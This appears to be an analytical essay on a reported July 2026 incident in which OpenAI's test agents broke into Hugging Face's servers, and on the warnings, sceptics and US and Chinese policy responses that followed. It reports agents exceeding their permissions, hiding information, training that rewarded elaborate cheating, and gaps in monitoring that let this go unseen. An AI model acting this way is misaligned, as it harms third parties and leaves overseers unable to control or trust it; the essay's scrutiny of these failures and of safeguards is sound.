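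80,000 Hours encourages people to work on such risks, and its *'Warning shots' for AI* said that "we are losing control of AI agents". But OpenAI lost only oversight in July, because it could still stop its agents once it knew about them. In a blog post quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that it was "totally consistent with public evidence" that agents had set up lasting operations inside OpenAI after 12 July. Even if the public evidence doesn't rule this out, that doesn't show it happened.

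### The warnings of September

The warnings that year included a letter from AI company employees in July and, much more dramatically, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Tribune reports that two more researchers, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, left within days and voiced similar fears.

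Coxon was warning about self-improvement, the subject of the paper that Chan and colleagues published later that month. The July agents wrote tools and shared discoveries, but they didn't make themselves or their successors more intelligent. The breach is good evidence that companies can fail to supervise their agents, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion is near.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, covered both problems. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Evaluators might have noticed in June that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover its internal tests. Slowing the pace addresses the problem of self-improvement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and Altman promised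 that OpenAI would do the same. In an interview, Amodei also floated a literal "kill switch", which would be as useful against an agent merely trying to pass a test as against one like Skynet.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further than Amodei, arguing that extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. Part of the argument in his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that companies train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, and so can't be sure what goals the systems will have. The events of July support this part, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating that it did not want. But cheating on a test is very different from killing everybody, and those events provide little evidence about how a system would get from one to the other.

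### Can anyone test a prediction of extinction?

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who is sceptical of such warnings, objects that they can't be falsified. If people are still here in 2036, someone who predicted extinction can say it is merely late, and if the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to check it.

She is right about a bare forecast of extinction, but people who make such forecasts often also make smaller claims that others can test. Researchers could check Cotra's six-month prediction by giving agents a mock company and seeing whether they can set up a hidden operation and keep it running. Patel's suggestion is harder to test, because the public evidence would be the same whether there was a well-hidden operation or no operation.

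Confident reassurance has the same weakness. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "a 0 per cent chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, a claim that only the event itself could disprove.

The computer scientist Eric Xing raises a different objection, that destroying humanity would be physically very difficult. The agents of July did all their damage through computers. To kill everyone, a system would have to reach people on every continent. It would also need power stations and chip factories to keep working afterwards, or it would soon shut down too. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could come within a few years. It is a weaker reason over several decades, because people may build the necessary robots and put AI in charge of them. A virus would also spread without robots, which is one reason Chan and colleagues worry about AI that speeds up biology.

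### The charge that fear sells

Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, complained that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important". Stephen Messer himself co-founded a technology company. He supports his case mostly with figures on jobs, such as an American unemployment rate that stayed between 4.3% and 4.5%. These figures are evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment, but they have no bearing on whether agents can break into servers.

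Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, raised the more specific suspicion that a general slowdown would suit the companies already in the lead. He hoped this was too cynical but couldn't rule it out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, similarly warned against letting companies use safety to win rules that would serve as a "moat" against competitors.

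This suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But the July breach was bad publicity for OpenAI, which had to admit that it had missed early signs and which delayed research at what it called significant cost. There are commercial interests on the other side too, since a slowdown would leave Huang's company with unsold chips. Knowing the motive behind a warning doesn't establish whether it is true, but it is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, and METR's inquiry provided some.

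Yann LeCun also called the talk of extinction "bullshit". Even if he is right about the limits of language models, the July agents were capable enough to break into another company.

### Three stories in one

By September the news often presented the breach, self-improvement and the robot revolt as a single story. OpenAI had announced a "security incident", while the BBC's headline, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, was that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". An agent that acts without permission is rogue in one sense, but the word also suggests a machine with a will of its own.

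The Tribune's article shows how easily the fear of superintelligence merges with reports of real incidents. It opens with Coxon's warning about self-improving superintelligence, then covers Hugging Face under the heading "When AI goes rogue". Near the end it says, "This isn't Terminator yet." It reaches a moderate conclusion, that companies should have to prove they can control AI before giving it more power. But "yet" implies that the July agents were an early stage of Skynet, and the investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to destroy people, as Skynet does.

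In the same month, an American broadcaster published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). Siegler argued in his column that nobody knows what will happen, and illustrated it with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

Sceptics also mix the stories together. Messer listed "The models breaking free. Digital consciousness escaping the lab" as parts of the same sales pitch. By the time he wrote that in October, models had broken out of their test environment, but nobody had shown that any of them was conscious. Treating the two as one fear lets readers dismiss the actual breakouts along with the unproven claim of consciousness.

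A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler description than "rogue agency": the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found that hiding information helped. This fits the evidence well, but it is not reassuring, because companies want agents that try very hard.

### What governments did

Trump treated AI mainly as a race. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said "Whoever wins AI wins" and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Vinge thought a ban would fail for a similar reason. But a lead over China doesn't prevent an American company's agents from breaking into another company's servers.

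In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The scheme would probably have missed the July breach, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, addresses the incidents more directly. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

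- internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the company's board to review the audits and enforce remedies.

These would be sensible precautions against another breach like the one in July. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers only the companies that signed it, while OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anybody can download, to have comparable abilities soon. The phrase "training and deployment" could also leave a gap, because the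 July breach happened during testing.

None of the four layers limits how quickly companies may automate AI research or requires them to report their progress, which is what Chan and colleagues had asked for the day before. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that the vice president praised this choice at the event.

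Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The change may have made AI sound more promising, but it did nothing about the incidents or self-improvement. It also made the debate more confusing, because the term now covers even the chatbot Trump chose the same day to help people find government services.

The FTC was meanwhile investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts links the investigation to the breaches, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Such an investigation can lead to a penalty for misleading customers, but only after the company has misled them. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The group, which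 has Ferguson as one of its vice chairs, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

### An alert channel with China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

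Rogue agents could realistically cause a dangerous misunderstanding between governments. If agents from an American company had broken into a Chinese one in July, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken it for an attack by the United States. A prompt warning might have prevented retaliation, but the US government couldn't have given one before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

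Bessent also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Better tests could also help track self-improvement if they measured how much AI research a model can do without people. But neither country agreed to slow down, and Bessent expected them to keep competing.

### Deadlines for the accord

On 3 December, American officials met the companies that had signed the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then.

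How much this achieves will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor free to ask which tests OpenAI's monitoring covered could have found the gap before July.
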